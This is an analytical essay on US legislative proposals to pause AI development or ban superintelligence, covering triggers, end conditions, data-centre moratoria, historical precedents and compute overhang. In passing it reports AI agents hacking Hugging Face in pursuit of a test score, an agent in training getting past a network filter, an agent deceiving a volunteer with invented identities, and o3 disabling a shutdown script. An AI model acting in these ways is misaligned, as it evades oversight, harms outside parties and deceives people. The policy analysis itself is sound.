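A pause could also apply to automated AI research, which Casar has said his bill targets. The bill's list of signs that a developer is approaching superintelligence includes the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, according to *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*, a report by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber. Such a rule could cover a dangerous developer with little compute, but it would miss one whose human researchers trained a bigger model.

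The bill's "greatly accelerate" threshold is hard to apply because AI already helps with research. Software engineers use it to write code, and a program that suggests the next line differs only by degree from one that designs and runs experiments overnight. Applying the threshold also requires a baseline, and there is no agreed measure of how fast research would go without AI. Caleb Max, who leads an industry group that favours business-friendly AI laws, told reporters that some executives could say they had already passed the threshold, which would make the bill a ban on AI in practice. Max opposes the bill, but a company's lawyers would make the same argument in court.

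Outsiders can't see how a company uses its models internally, but an inspector with access to its logs could check how much compute its AI agents use for experiments and whether a person approved each training run. Approval is easy to fake, because a manager can sign whatever the model proposes without reviewing it. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would be easier to enforce, because an inspector would need to know only when the company finished the new model and when its researchers first used it, not how much the model sped up their work. The company could still use its previous model during the wait.

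### Data-centre construction

Data centres are large, need a lot of electricity and take a long time to build, so a government can find them without access to anyone's software. Sanders's construction bill from March, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026, S. 4214), would apply from the day it became law. Companies could not start a new AI data centre, finish one under construction or upgrade an existing one.

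The bill covers any site that a company uses to develop or run AI models "at scale", which it does not define. It also covers sites with a capacity above 20 megawatts if they can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or use liquid to cool the hardware. Some ordinary data centres would qualify under this second test. The megawatt limit also becomes less effective over time, much as a compute threshold does, because newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity. An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress avoided this problem by defining a covered data centre by its computing capacity. It set the minimum at 10²⁰ operations. If that means operations per second, it equals the top speed of about 100,000 H100 chips.

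Safety rules alone would not end the moratorium. Congress would first have to pass one or more laws under which:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release;
- workers share in the gains from AI, and policies prevent it from displacing them;
- new data centres do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies;
- local communities can refuse a data centre, and the ones that go ahead create union jobs.

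One of these laws would also have to say expressly that the moratorium was over. A Congress that agreed on every safety question could therefore keep construction halted because it disagreed about wages. But the local conditions may attract voters who never think about superintelligence. Landes reports that about 45 American communities voted on data-centre measures in November 2026 and that about 33 restrictive ones passed, mostly because of worries about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

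To stop companies from building elsewhere, the bill would prohibit exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres or large-scale AI work to any country without comparable laws. The ban would also cover resale between foreign countries and transfers within one. Since "comparable" refers to the whole list above, including the labour rules, probably no country would qualify at first, so both China and American allies would lose access to this hardware. Data centres that use only Chinese chips could keep expanding.

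The bill does not limit what companies do with the chips they already have. The Secretary of Energy could inspect existing data centres and would publish quarterly reports on their water, energy, emissions, noise and jobs, but the reports would not have to cover which models a site trains or how much compute it uses.

The moratorium could nevertheless slow progress considerably. In Epoch AI's median projection, the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6 times a year. If methods also improve threefold a year, the combined effect is like multiplying compute by about 14 each year. With no new chips and no larger runs, the gain would be only the threefold improvement from better methods. A company could add to that for a while by moving chips from serving customers to training.

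## Starting a pause and deciding when it ends

After settling what a pause covers, legislators have to decide what starts it and what ends it. The best-known call for an AI pause, made in 2023, was for laboratories to stop immediately for at least six months.

### The letter of March 2023

Within weeks of GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for a six-month pause on training more powerful systems. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes the signatories' demand that the pause be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, while governments would set up regulators and begin tracking large amounts of compute. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk, Bengio, Russell and the Apple co-founder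 Steve Wozniak, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. In December 2025 he was still saying that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could, according to the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. A rival that wanted to comply with the request also could not have known when its own model became "more powerful" than GPT-4, because OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used for GPT-4.

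Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He argues that the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are a "gold mine" for such research. His objection is fair for laboratory work, but the signatories also wanted time to build regulators, which did not depend on how capable the models were.

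### What should trigger a pause

If a pause begins on the day a law takes effect, nobody has to argue over test results or accidents first. The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act promise such an "immediate pause" in the announcement that Orlando Advocate reprints. But companies can read a bill months before it becomes law and rush to finish their largest training runs. The law also has to deal with runs already in progress. Stopping one need not waste the work, since developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from the last one. The Act's pause would also begin before the new department had hired anyone, so an existing agency would have to enforce it for the first few months.

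A law could instead wait until a model shows a dangerous ability in a test. This would not restrict development until the danger appears, and it fits Bostrom's preference for a short, late pause. But it depends on tests that are not yet reliable, and the developer sees the results first, usually when it has a finished product to sell. The wording of the trigger also matters a great deal. Reuters reported that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the level of hacking ability the company calls critical. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, but still released the model within a month. A rule that required proof of the ability would have let the paused work continue.

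Waiting for an incident has political advantages because voters and companies can see what went wrong, but it is slow. OpenAI's agents first misbehaved in May and attacked Hugging Face in mid-July, and the company announced a pause in training on 18 August. An incident trigger also requires a duty to report incidents and a way to tell serious ones from ordinary software bugs. It would be useless against the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, because they expect no second chance.

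If an incident triggers a pause, regulators could stop only the developer concerned for a few weeks, and extend the order to other companies if they found the same fault there. Amodei thinks the fault is industry-wide, and wants every frontier company to act as though the July attack had happened to it.

### The companies' own pauses

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, whatever its competitors did. It then rewrote the policy so that, as Semafor described it, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors pressed ahead. The company reasoned that if only careful developers stopped, careless ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety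 research on the most capable models.

The argument is reasonable for any single company, but it makes a voluntary system weak. When the race is close, no company has much of a lead, so the promise lapses when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. In the same month, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, according to the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

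Companies nevertheless paused parts of their work several times in the following months. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release. (In reinforcement learning, software rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.) OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations, halted its external cybersecurity tests over the summer. It also suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

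OpenAI's August pause did not solve the problem. On 20 September, about three weeks after the large run was free to start, an agent in training got past a network filter and reached a public chatbot. The Greek technology site Infocom, citing TechCrunch, reports that users' images leaked as a result and that OpenAI had to deal with unauthorised access to government websites. OpenAI then announced a much wider pause, covering training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. At the end of November, OpenAI was citing this pause as proof that it would accept a competitive disadvantage for safety, and TechCrunch was asking whether the pause had ended.

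Anthropic's latest delay was a precaution. On 30 November the company postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the delay. The company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It says it has also fixed over 18,000 security issues. Smaller research projects continue, and Anthropic had released two new models on 9 November.

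After training a model that advances its capabilities, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using that model to help build a successor, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Amodei proposes a minimum of 60 days for everyone. He promises to extend the training delay if he is not satisfied by January.

These pauses show that a frontier company can stop large parts of its work at short notice and survive. Six weeks matters when, by Amodei's estimate, the leading American companies are a few months apart. But in every case the company chose the scope of the pause and decided when the problem was fixed, and OpenAI's first judgement was wrong or at least premature. These pauses are also weak evidence about a halt lasting years, which would give investors and staff time to leave.

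### Choosing how a pause ends

Legislators can set a pause to end on a fixed date or when a specified event occurs. If they use an event, the one they choose determines who controls how long the pause lasts.

| The pause ends | Who controls the end | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| on a fixed date | Congress, in advance | the safety work is unfinished |
| when an agency has its staff | the president, the Senate and whoever sets the budget | officials withhold or rush appointments |
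| when rules are in force | the agency and the courts | weak rules end it early, lawsuits prolong it |
| when someone shows the technology is safe | scientists or a regulator | nobody can meet the standard |

A fixed end date is hard to manipulate, and companies can plan for it, but they can also simply wait for it to arrive. Requiring proof of safety gives developers a reason to do the research, but the proof may never come. This requirement works when investigators know what went wrong. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes and let it fly again 20 months later, once Boeing had changed the flight-control software that investigators blamed. Nobody could identify a comparable single fault in a superintelligence that has not been built.

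The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition that can end only with scientific consensus and public support, but it does not specify who would decide when either exists. A legislature that copied the wording would leave that decision to a court or to whoever was in government.

### The condition in the bill

The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act have described the end of their pause in several ways. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office said on 3 September that the pause would last until a federal regulator had established safety rules. Sanders and Casar's summary adds that the regulator must be "up and running". The Standard reports that, under the House bill, the new department would have to be fully staffed and have its required rules in place before the pause could end.

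"Fully staffed" is a poor condition for ending the pause. Large agencies always have vacancies, so the pause might never end if the condition is taken literally. If it is read loosely, a secretary could declare the department complete with 50 people. Congress could keep the department small by withholding funds, and the Senate could refuse to confirm a secretary, as it once did with the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Congress created the bureau in July 2010. The following May, 44 Republican senators, enough to block a vote, said they would accept no director until Congress had curbed the bureau's powers. The Senate didn't confirm one until July 2013.

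Depriving the consumer bureau of resources helped the banks it was meant to supervise, but doing the same to the AI department would keep AI companies out of frontier training. Opponents of regulation would therefore have a reason to staff the department quickly, ideally with people who shared their views, while supporters of a long pause could gain by obstructing an agency they had fought to create. A drafter could prevent much of this maneuvering by specifying which posts must be filled, such as a confirmed secretary and enough testers to review a stated number of models at once.

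The rules are an easier target for anyone who wants a short pause. A president hostile to the law could appoint a secretary who put rules in place by issuing two pages telling each developer to certify that its own model was safe. That secretary could also raise the compute threshold in the yearly adjustment. A secretary with the opposite aim could turn the pause into a ban by demanding proof that a model would never cause a catastrophe, which no developer could give. Lawsuits from both sides would add delay. The statute should specify whether companies must stop again if a court strikes down the rules after the pause has ended.

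Adequate rules would at least specify which tests a developer must run before, during and after training, who checks the results, which results stop a run, and which official can order the stop. They would also have to cover models that a company uses only internally. Congress could write these minimum requirements into the statute and have a body outside the department confirm that the rules meet them. Strict deployment approvals after the pause could limit the harm from weak rules, but the same department would grant those approvals.

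A deadline alone would not ensure that the rules are written on time. Three years after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank financial reforms in 2010, agencies had missed more than half of the rulemaking deadlines that had come due. The law therefore has to set out what happens if the deadline passes without rules. If the pause then ends automatically, companies gain by delaying the rules, but if it continues, the department can prolong it by doing nothing. Requiring Congress to vote each year on extending the pause would at least make elected politicians responsible for whether it continues.

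### How earlier moratoria ended

The American pause on **gain-of-function research** ended much as the bill's pause would. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The pause halted 21 projects, though the National Institutes of Health later let ten of them resume as exceptions. It lasted until December 2017, when the health department issued a framework under which a panel would review such proposals before funding them. The framework met the formal condition for ending the pause but didn't settle whether the experiments should go ahead. The panel went on to review only a handful of projects, and critics complained that too few reached it and that it deliberated in secret. In May 2025 President Trump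 ordered another halt to funding and a replacement policy.

Scientists paused their own work much faster in 1974. That July, Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to defer certain experiments with **recombinant DNA**, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for instance, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. Riskier experiments required better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments remained off limits. Federal guidelines followed in June 1976, and regulators relaxed them over the next few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

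The conditions were unusually favourable because few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public grants, and a seven-month delay put hardly any money at stake. Researchers could also test precautions on a small scale before anyone did the dangerous work. There are few frontier AI companies too, but their investors expect them to keep going.

The **nuclear test moratorium** had no agreed way to end. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty, after a year in which the Americans alone had set off 77 devices. They had not agreed on a treaty by the end of 1959, when President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume but would give notice first. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume,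 and within about ten weeks it had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest explosion ever made. It must have been preparing while the moratorium was still in effect. The United States resumed two weeks after the first Soviet test. The negotiations still contributed to a treaty that the three governments signed in 1963, which banned all tests except those underground.

Calls for a moratorium on **heritable gene editing**, which changes DNA that children will inherit, are the closest precedent for the 2025 statement on superintelligence. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to use the technique on embryos meant for pregnancy until it was safe enough and had "broad societal consensus". They had no power to enforce this. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited, and a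 Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. After his announcement, Berg and 17 others proposed a worldwide moratorium for a fixed period, perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself. Governments never adopted it, although dozens already had laws against the practice. Those laws and general disapproval have probably kept such births rare. A superintelligence ban that was broken just as rarely could still fail, because a single system built in secret might cause the harm the ban was meant to prevent.

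### What builds up during a pause

The Soviet tests of 1961 are an example of work that accumulates during a pause and is released all at once when the pause ends. The AI equivalent is a compute overhang, in which chips and methods build up while nobody may train a large model, and the first model after the pause uses all of them. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that reaching AGI sooner might be safer partly because it would leave less of an overhang.

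Suppose a pause lasts two years. Pilz and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the performance of leading AI clusters had grown about 2.5-fold a year. The largest training runs have grown faster than that, partly because companies also train for longer. Suppose also that methods improve threefold a year, as in the earlier example. Multiplying the gains from clusters and methods gives the growth in effective compute, the amount of compute a developer would need to get the same result with today's methods.

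| During the two years | Gain in chips | Gain in methods | Effective compute at restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| clusters and research both continue | 2.5² = 6.25 | 3² = 9 | about 56 times |
| clusters stop growing, research continues | 1 | 9 | 9 times |
| both stop | 1 | 1 | no change |

A 56-fold jump is a little less than the increase in raw compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates at nearly 70-fold. Developers would make it in a single step, with no intermediate models to study for faults. If Sanders's data-centre bill passed alongside a pause, it would reduce the jump towards ninefold. Banning the search for better training methods as well would remove the rest, but the ban would cover work in universities and a good deal of safety research.

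The most important objection is that developers would have made the same 56-fold gain in effective compute over those two years without a pause, and would have had time to build on it. When they restart, they only catch up with the old trend. The concern about an overhang is therefore that the change would be sudden. This matters if people learn to control AI mainly through experience with slightly weaker versions, and much less if two years of research on existing models would teach them as much.

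Even without restrictions on clusters or methods, progress on both would probably slow during the pause. Companies buy chips partly to train new models, so they would buy fewer if they couldn't train, though they would still need many to serve customers. Methods might also improve more slowly without large training runs to test them in. If clusters grew by only 50% a year and methods improved by a factor of two each year, the jump after two years would be ninefold (1.5² × 2²).

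Regulators can also spread out the restart. For example, they could let the limit on training compute triple every six months, which is ninefold a year. If clusters kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the limit would catch up with the 6.25-fold backlog of chips in roughly a year and a half. Developers would still have the ninefold gain from better methods on the first day. This approach needs a regulator that can resist pressure from companies with billions of dollars' worth of partly idle chips.

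Automated AI research makes the problem worse. A company with 6.25 times as many chips could run at least 6.25 times as many copies of an AI researcher when the pause ended, and the copies could start improving methods at once. Laboratories might then overtake the old trend after all. This risk seems serious enough that any pause longer than about a year should include a staged restart, with separate limits on training compute and on the use of new models for research. How rivals in other countries would use the same two years is a separate and possibly larger question.

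### Slowing down without stopping

Many people in the industry would rather avoid stopping and restarting. They propose "pacing the frontier" instead. Amodei uses the phrase in his September essay, where he links it to the letter that employees of AI companies published in July, and says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time over each model to align and secure it, and the embedded evaluators would confirm that they had. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and eventually their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

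Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. Researchers would spend it on alignment, more careful testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman agreed within days. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also endorsed the idea but added that research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would be a much weaker commitment than a slowdown, since laboratories would still run ever more capable models internally. President Trump rejected a slowdown altogether, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

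Pacing can delay AI development as much as a pause can. In the overhang example, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year. If companies agreed to take two years over each 7.5-fold step, they would need four years to reach the point they would otherwise reach in two, and they would see the intermediate models on the way. But chips and methods would still accumulate. After two years the companies would be using about a seventh of the effective compute available to them, and any one of them could break the agreement and jump ahead. This overhang is smaller than the one a full stop would leave, but the companies that could use it would already have large training runs under way.

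Enforcing a pace also requires measuring it. Under OpenAI's proposed capability limits, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models crossed each limit. Each limit is in effect a conditional pause that ends with evidence of safety. Infocom reports that the evidence for the first limit would concern whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. OpenAI would set the limits mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. A perplexity of ten means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next tokens. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that the measure doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI computed its published figures with internal code, so nobody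 outside the company can verify them.

Sanders argues against pacing by saying that a driver racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease off the gas. His analogy assumes that the danger is close, and Amodei answers that companies can see far enough ahead to avoid it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and Amodei believes that AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

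In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi says Amodei does not explain why he believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. The answer would distinguish people who object to pausing unilaterally from those who do not want to pause at all. Thezvi also thinks the first step has already fallen short, because laboratories have let evaluators in without giving them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets.

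## Writing a permanent ban on superintelligence

A pause leaves open whether anyone may build superintelligence after it ends. A permanent ban would settle that, but its drafters have to define a system that does not yet exist, in terms that apply before a developer finishes building one. A broad definition will cover chatbots that people already use. If the definition is narrow, a developer may not learn that it has broken the law until it tests a finished superintelligence.

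### Which people, and which tasks

The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act have defined superintelligence in several ways. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September 2026 covers AI that exhibits, "or can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across a "broad range of domains or tasks". Their press release of 23 September, reprinted by Orlando Advocate, covers AI that exceeds human abilities "across most domains". According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill they introduced that day covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. The introduction to the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence had set a much higher threshold, describing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

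| Text | What counts as superintelligence | Does a 2026 frontier model qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, 3 September | matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains or tasks | probably |
| Bill, 23 September | exceeds people in most domains or tasks | perhaps, depending on the people and the tasks |
| Press release, 23 September | exceeds people across most domains | less likely, but arguable |
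| Statement, October 2025 | significantly outperforms everyone on essentially all cognitive tasks | no |

The word "match" makes the summary so broad that it would ban AGI as well as superintelligence. Axios reported that OpenAI's president thought Astra might already be AGI. If he was right, the sponsors proposed their ban on the same day OpenAI released a product it would cover. A prosecutor could quote him, although he had a commercial reason to say it.

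"Exceed" is stricter, but neither the summary nor the release specifies which humans the AI must exceed. Frontier models write software and pass professional exams that most adults would fail, so a model might easily exceed a typical adult on most written tasks. It would do much worse against an experienced specialist in each field, and worse still against the best person in the world.

The result also depends on whether an examiner counts domains or tasks. Suppose a regulator lists ten fields with 100 tasks in each, and a model beats specialists at 95 tasks in each of four fields and 40 in each of the other six. It wins 620 of the 1,000 tasks, a majority, but leads in only four of the ten fields. The bill's phrase "domains or tasks" would let a prosecutor choose the count that produced a violation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, has this sort of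 problem in mind in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), where he calls the proposal naive about benchmarking and fears that authoritarians could play games with the rules. A government could, for instance, pick tests that a disfavoured company's model would pass and a friendly company's would not.

Without the summary's phrase "can easily be modified", a developer could stop just short of the prohibited level and let a customer do the last week of fine-tuning. But a modification that is easy for a company with 100,000 chips may be impossible for a university, and the developer may not know what its model could do after a change nobody has tried. The statute would have to specify how much compute and effort a modification can take and still count as easy.

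Casar's own explanation is far narrower than any of these definitions. In WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), he describes AI that is smarter than humans, impossible to control, able to defy an order to turn off, and perhaps capable of developing weapons of mass destruction. A system would need most or all of these properties to fit, and no current model has them all. But the bill joins its definitions with "or", so a system need only meet one of them.

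Drafters could also measure an AI's independence. The definition in the Senate's 2025 bill on AI risk evaluation begins with the ability to operate autonomously for long periods, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Examiners can time that, but an AI could run a greenhouse unattended for a year without posing much of a threat. The 2025 bill can use a loose definition because it does not ban anything on that basis. The U.S. Senate text calls for tests and for options to prevent or manage superintelligence, including potential nationalisation.

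A workable definition of superintelligence would name the comparison group, the list of tasks, the margin by which the AI has to outperform the group and the body that updates the list. For example, it could cover AI that beats a median professional at 90% of the tasks in 90% of listed occupations. The numbers would be arbitrary, but a company could tell in advance roughly how close its AI was to the limit. The examiners would need to keep some of the tasks secret so that developers could not train a model to fail them.

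### The power to disempower humanity

The bill's second definition covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, regardless of how their abilities compare with people's. This would include a system that understood only biology but could start a pandemic by itself, which a definition based on human abilities might miss. The second definition also directly addresses the danger that most supporters of a ban worry about.

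But examiners can't test whether a model could overthrow a government by letting it try. They would have to test smaller abilities, such as breaking into networks, copying itself, earning money and manipulating people, and then guess whether these together would be enough. The answer also depends on what the model has access to. A model that is harmless on one isolated computer might be dangerous if it had a robotic laboratory and could run ten thousand copies of itself. Unless the law specifies the test conditions, a developer and a prosecutor could test the same model in good faith and reach opposite results.

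The sponsors' summary also gives "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example of disempowerment. A model that writes persuasive propaganda in bulk could arguably undermine a government today. The press release mentions only overthrowing the government. That wording is better because "undermining" could cover a lot of political speech.

No 2026 model clearly meets this definition if "destruction or disempowerment" has its ordinary meaning. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a test score, and people regained control of them. But nobody can show where the legal line would fall between that attack and disempowerment.

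### Banning the steps that come before

The bill also bans systems that seem to be on the way to becoming a superintelligence, because examiners may recognise one too late. It defines a "precursor characteristic" as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and Reason counts six in the text. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and a company's internal use would count as deployment.

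The first capability on the list is automating or greatly accelerating AI research, and another is bypassing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The sponsors' summary also names subverting shutdown commands as a dangerous capability.

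Existing systems have shown signs of most of these traits. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. So did a model from Meta, after a misconfigured test gave it internet access, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. An agent that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing invented several identities to deceive a volunteer. In tests that Palisade Research published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, even after being told to allow the shutdown.

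The evidence on weapons is more ambiguous. The sponsors' press release claims that AI models can create never-before-seen viruses. In 2025 scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford did use AI to design new viruses that worked, but the viruses infect only bacteria, and the models were specialised ones trained on genomes. "Uplift" also has to be measured against what the user already knows. A chatbot that explains undergraduate chemistry helps a would-be poisoner who has never studied it, but not a professional chemist.

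### The objection that the ban covers today's AI

In November 2026 Del Schlangen argued in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the bill would outlaw AI that frontier laboratories already develop. He cites a press release in which the sponsors say today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of forbidden traits. Schlangen also cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of that acceleration to the use of AI in research. Lawyers could argue over whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research, but Schlangen points out that the bill does not qualify "automate" in this way.

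The best reply is that the sponsors meant to cover existing systems. Casar says in the press release that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including the ability of AI to develop new AI. Governments often ban possession of dangerous things, such as nerve gas, before the owner hurts anyone. The Office of Rep. Lieu describes a rival House bill that would let the Homeland Security secretary shut down or slow an AI model after certain events, including attempts to evade a shutdown order and conduct that has killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in economic damage. A law that waits for harm might act too late if the first harm came from a superintelligence.

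The sponsors could add that a press release isn't a statute. To "automate the process" of AI research may mean doing the whole job, from choosing a question to training the new model. A court could decide that current systems only help with parts of that job.

These replies justify restricting some existing models, but they don't make the wording clear enough to obey. Many voters who support a ban on superintelligence are probably thinking of a future machine, but the precursor rule could take away the chatbots they use now. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. That assurance is credible for a program that reads X-rays, but not for a general frontier model that a hospital also uses.

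Drafters could fix most of this by specifying how much of each trait is forbidden and what it is measured against. They might forbid a system that runs the full cycle of AI research without a person choosing the experiments, or one that gives a trained biologist much more help in making a weapon than published papers and ordinary software do. Self-modification needs an equally careful definition, because an agent that edits its own saved instructions is already changing how it will behave.

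The law also needs to specify what happens to a model when testers find one of the traits. The sponsors want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which makes sense only if the developer may keep the model during that work. Removing a dangerous capability can also remove useful ones. A model that can find software flaws can help people exploit or repair them, and developers have no reliable way to remove only the first use.

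Two narrower proposals target AI that improves itself. Casar told an interviewer in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement could be a priority for the new Congress and might win Republican votes. The existing bill uses that term once and doesn't define it, according to Reason. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* reports that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants at least a temporary ban on AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives without human input. His ban would last until the government had created guardrails. It mostly wouldn't cover current systems, because people still take part in the research, but a company could also avoid it by having a person give occasional approval.

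### Permanent or conditional

Congress could repeal a permanent ban with an ordinary law, so a permanent ban differs from a conditional one mainly in what companies and researchers can gain while the ban is in force.

Marcus supports a new AI agency and thinks a pause of several years may be necessary, but he opposes a permanent ban. He argues that a high bar that companies can eventually meet gives them an incentive to do safety research. Under the bill, a laboratory that solved the control problem would still not be allowed to build superintelligence. But a company that hopes for permission also has a reason to keep its chips and staff ready, fund friendly scientists and present its evidence in the best light, and a permanent ban weakens those incentives too.

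Supporters of a permanent ban can also argue that even if a superintelligence were proven controllable, the danger of concentrated power would remain. A superintelligence that obeyed its owner perfectly might even increase that danger.

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence partly answers this, because it would keep the prohibition until there was "strong public buy-in" as well as "broad scientific consensus" on safety. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quoted the demand in a draft of his data-centre bill and named two signatories, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI. Others included Steve Wozniak, the entrepreneur Richard Branson, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 people eventually signed. Such different people could agree partly because the text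 is only one sentence long and leaves all the details to others.

A legislature that wrote the first condition into law would have to choose the scientists. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that want to build superintelligence, or own shares in them. The legislature could use a panel from the national academies, bar members from having financial interests, and require a majority of, say, three-quarters. The panel would also have to define "safely", because experts could agree that a catastrophe was unlikely and still disagree about whether a 1% chance was acceptable.

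Public support is easier to measure but changes quickly. Casar told WYSO that the progressive think tank Data for Progress had found about 70% of Americans in favour of an immediate ban and about 25% opposed. If that is right, the second condition is clearly unmet, though the group is sympathetic to the sponsors and answers about an unfamiliar technology depend a lot on the wording. If a law tied the ban to polls, both sides would have a reason to commission their own. Requiring a vote of Congress would be more dependable, but then the conditional ban would end in the same way as the permanent one, except that Congress would get some scientific advice first.

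Marcus prefers a text by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. It would let narrow AI tools continue, along with systems well below the current frontier in software development, cyber and autonomous capabilities. Developers could build anything with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only if they first demonstrated "with high assurance" to a capable independent authority that they could control it. The restriction would apply well before superintelligence, and the authority could lift it for one system at a time. Approval wouldn't require a consensus of scientists, but a single captured or careless authority could let a dangerous system through.

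### OpenAI's rising ceiling

OpenAI would let developers build AI that exceeds human ability in steps, once they had shown adequate safeguards for each step. In "People must remain in control of the future", published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. According to the Turkish news channel Anews, they warned that even a system designed to do what people intend could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and they asked other leading developers to make the same commitment.

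The trade publication People Matters reports that the plan builds on a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He wanted developers to agree on how to measure progress and how much their monitoring of models must improve before each new step.

The bill would forbid the first system that exceeded people in most domains. OpenAI's plan assumes that such systems will exist and limits how far ahead of people they get, so it would not be a ban in the bill's sense. The limits could rise as human capabilities grow, as well as when safeguards improve. If those capabilities include what people can do with AI's help, each new model would raise the human baseline and therefore the limit for the next model.

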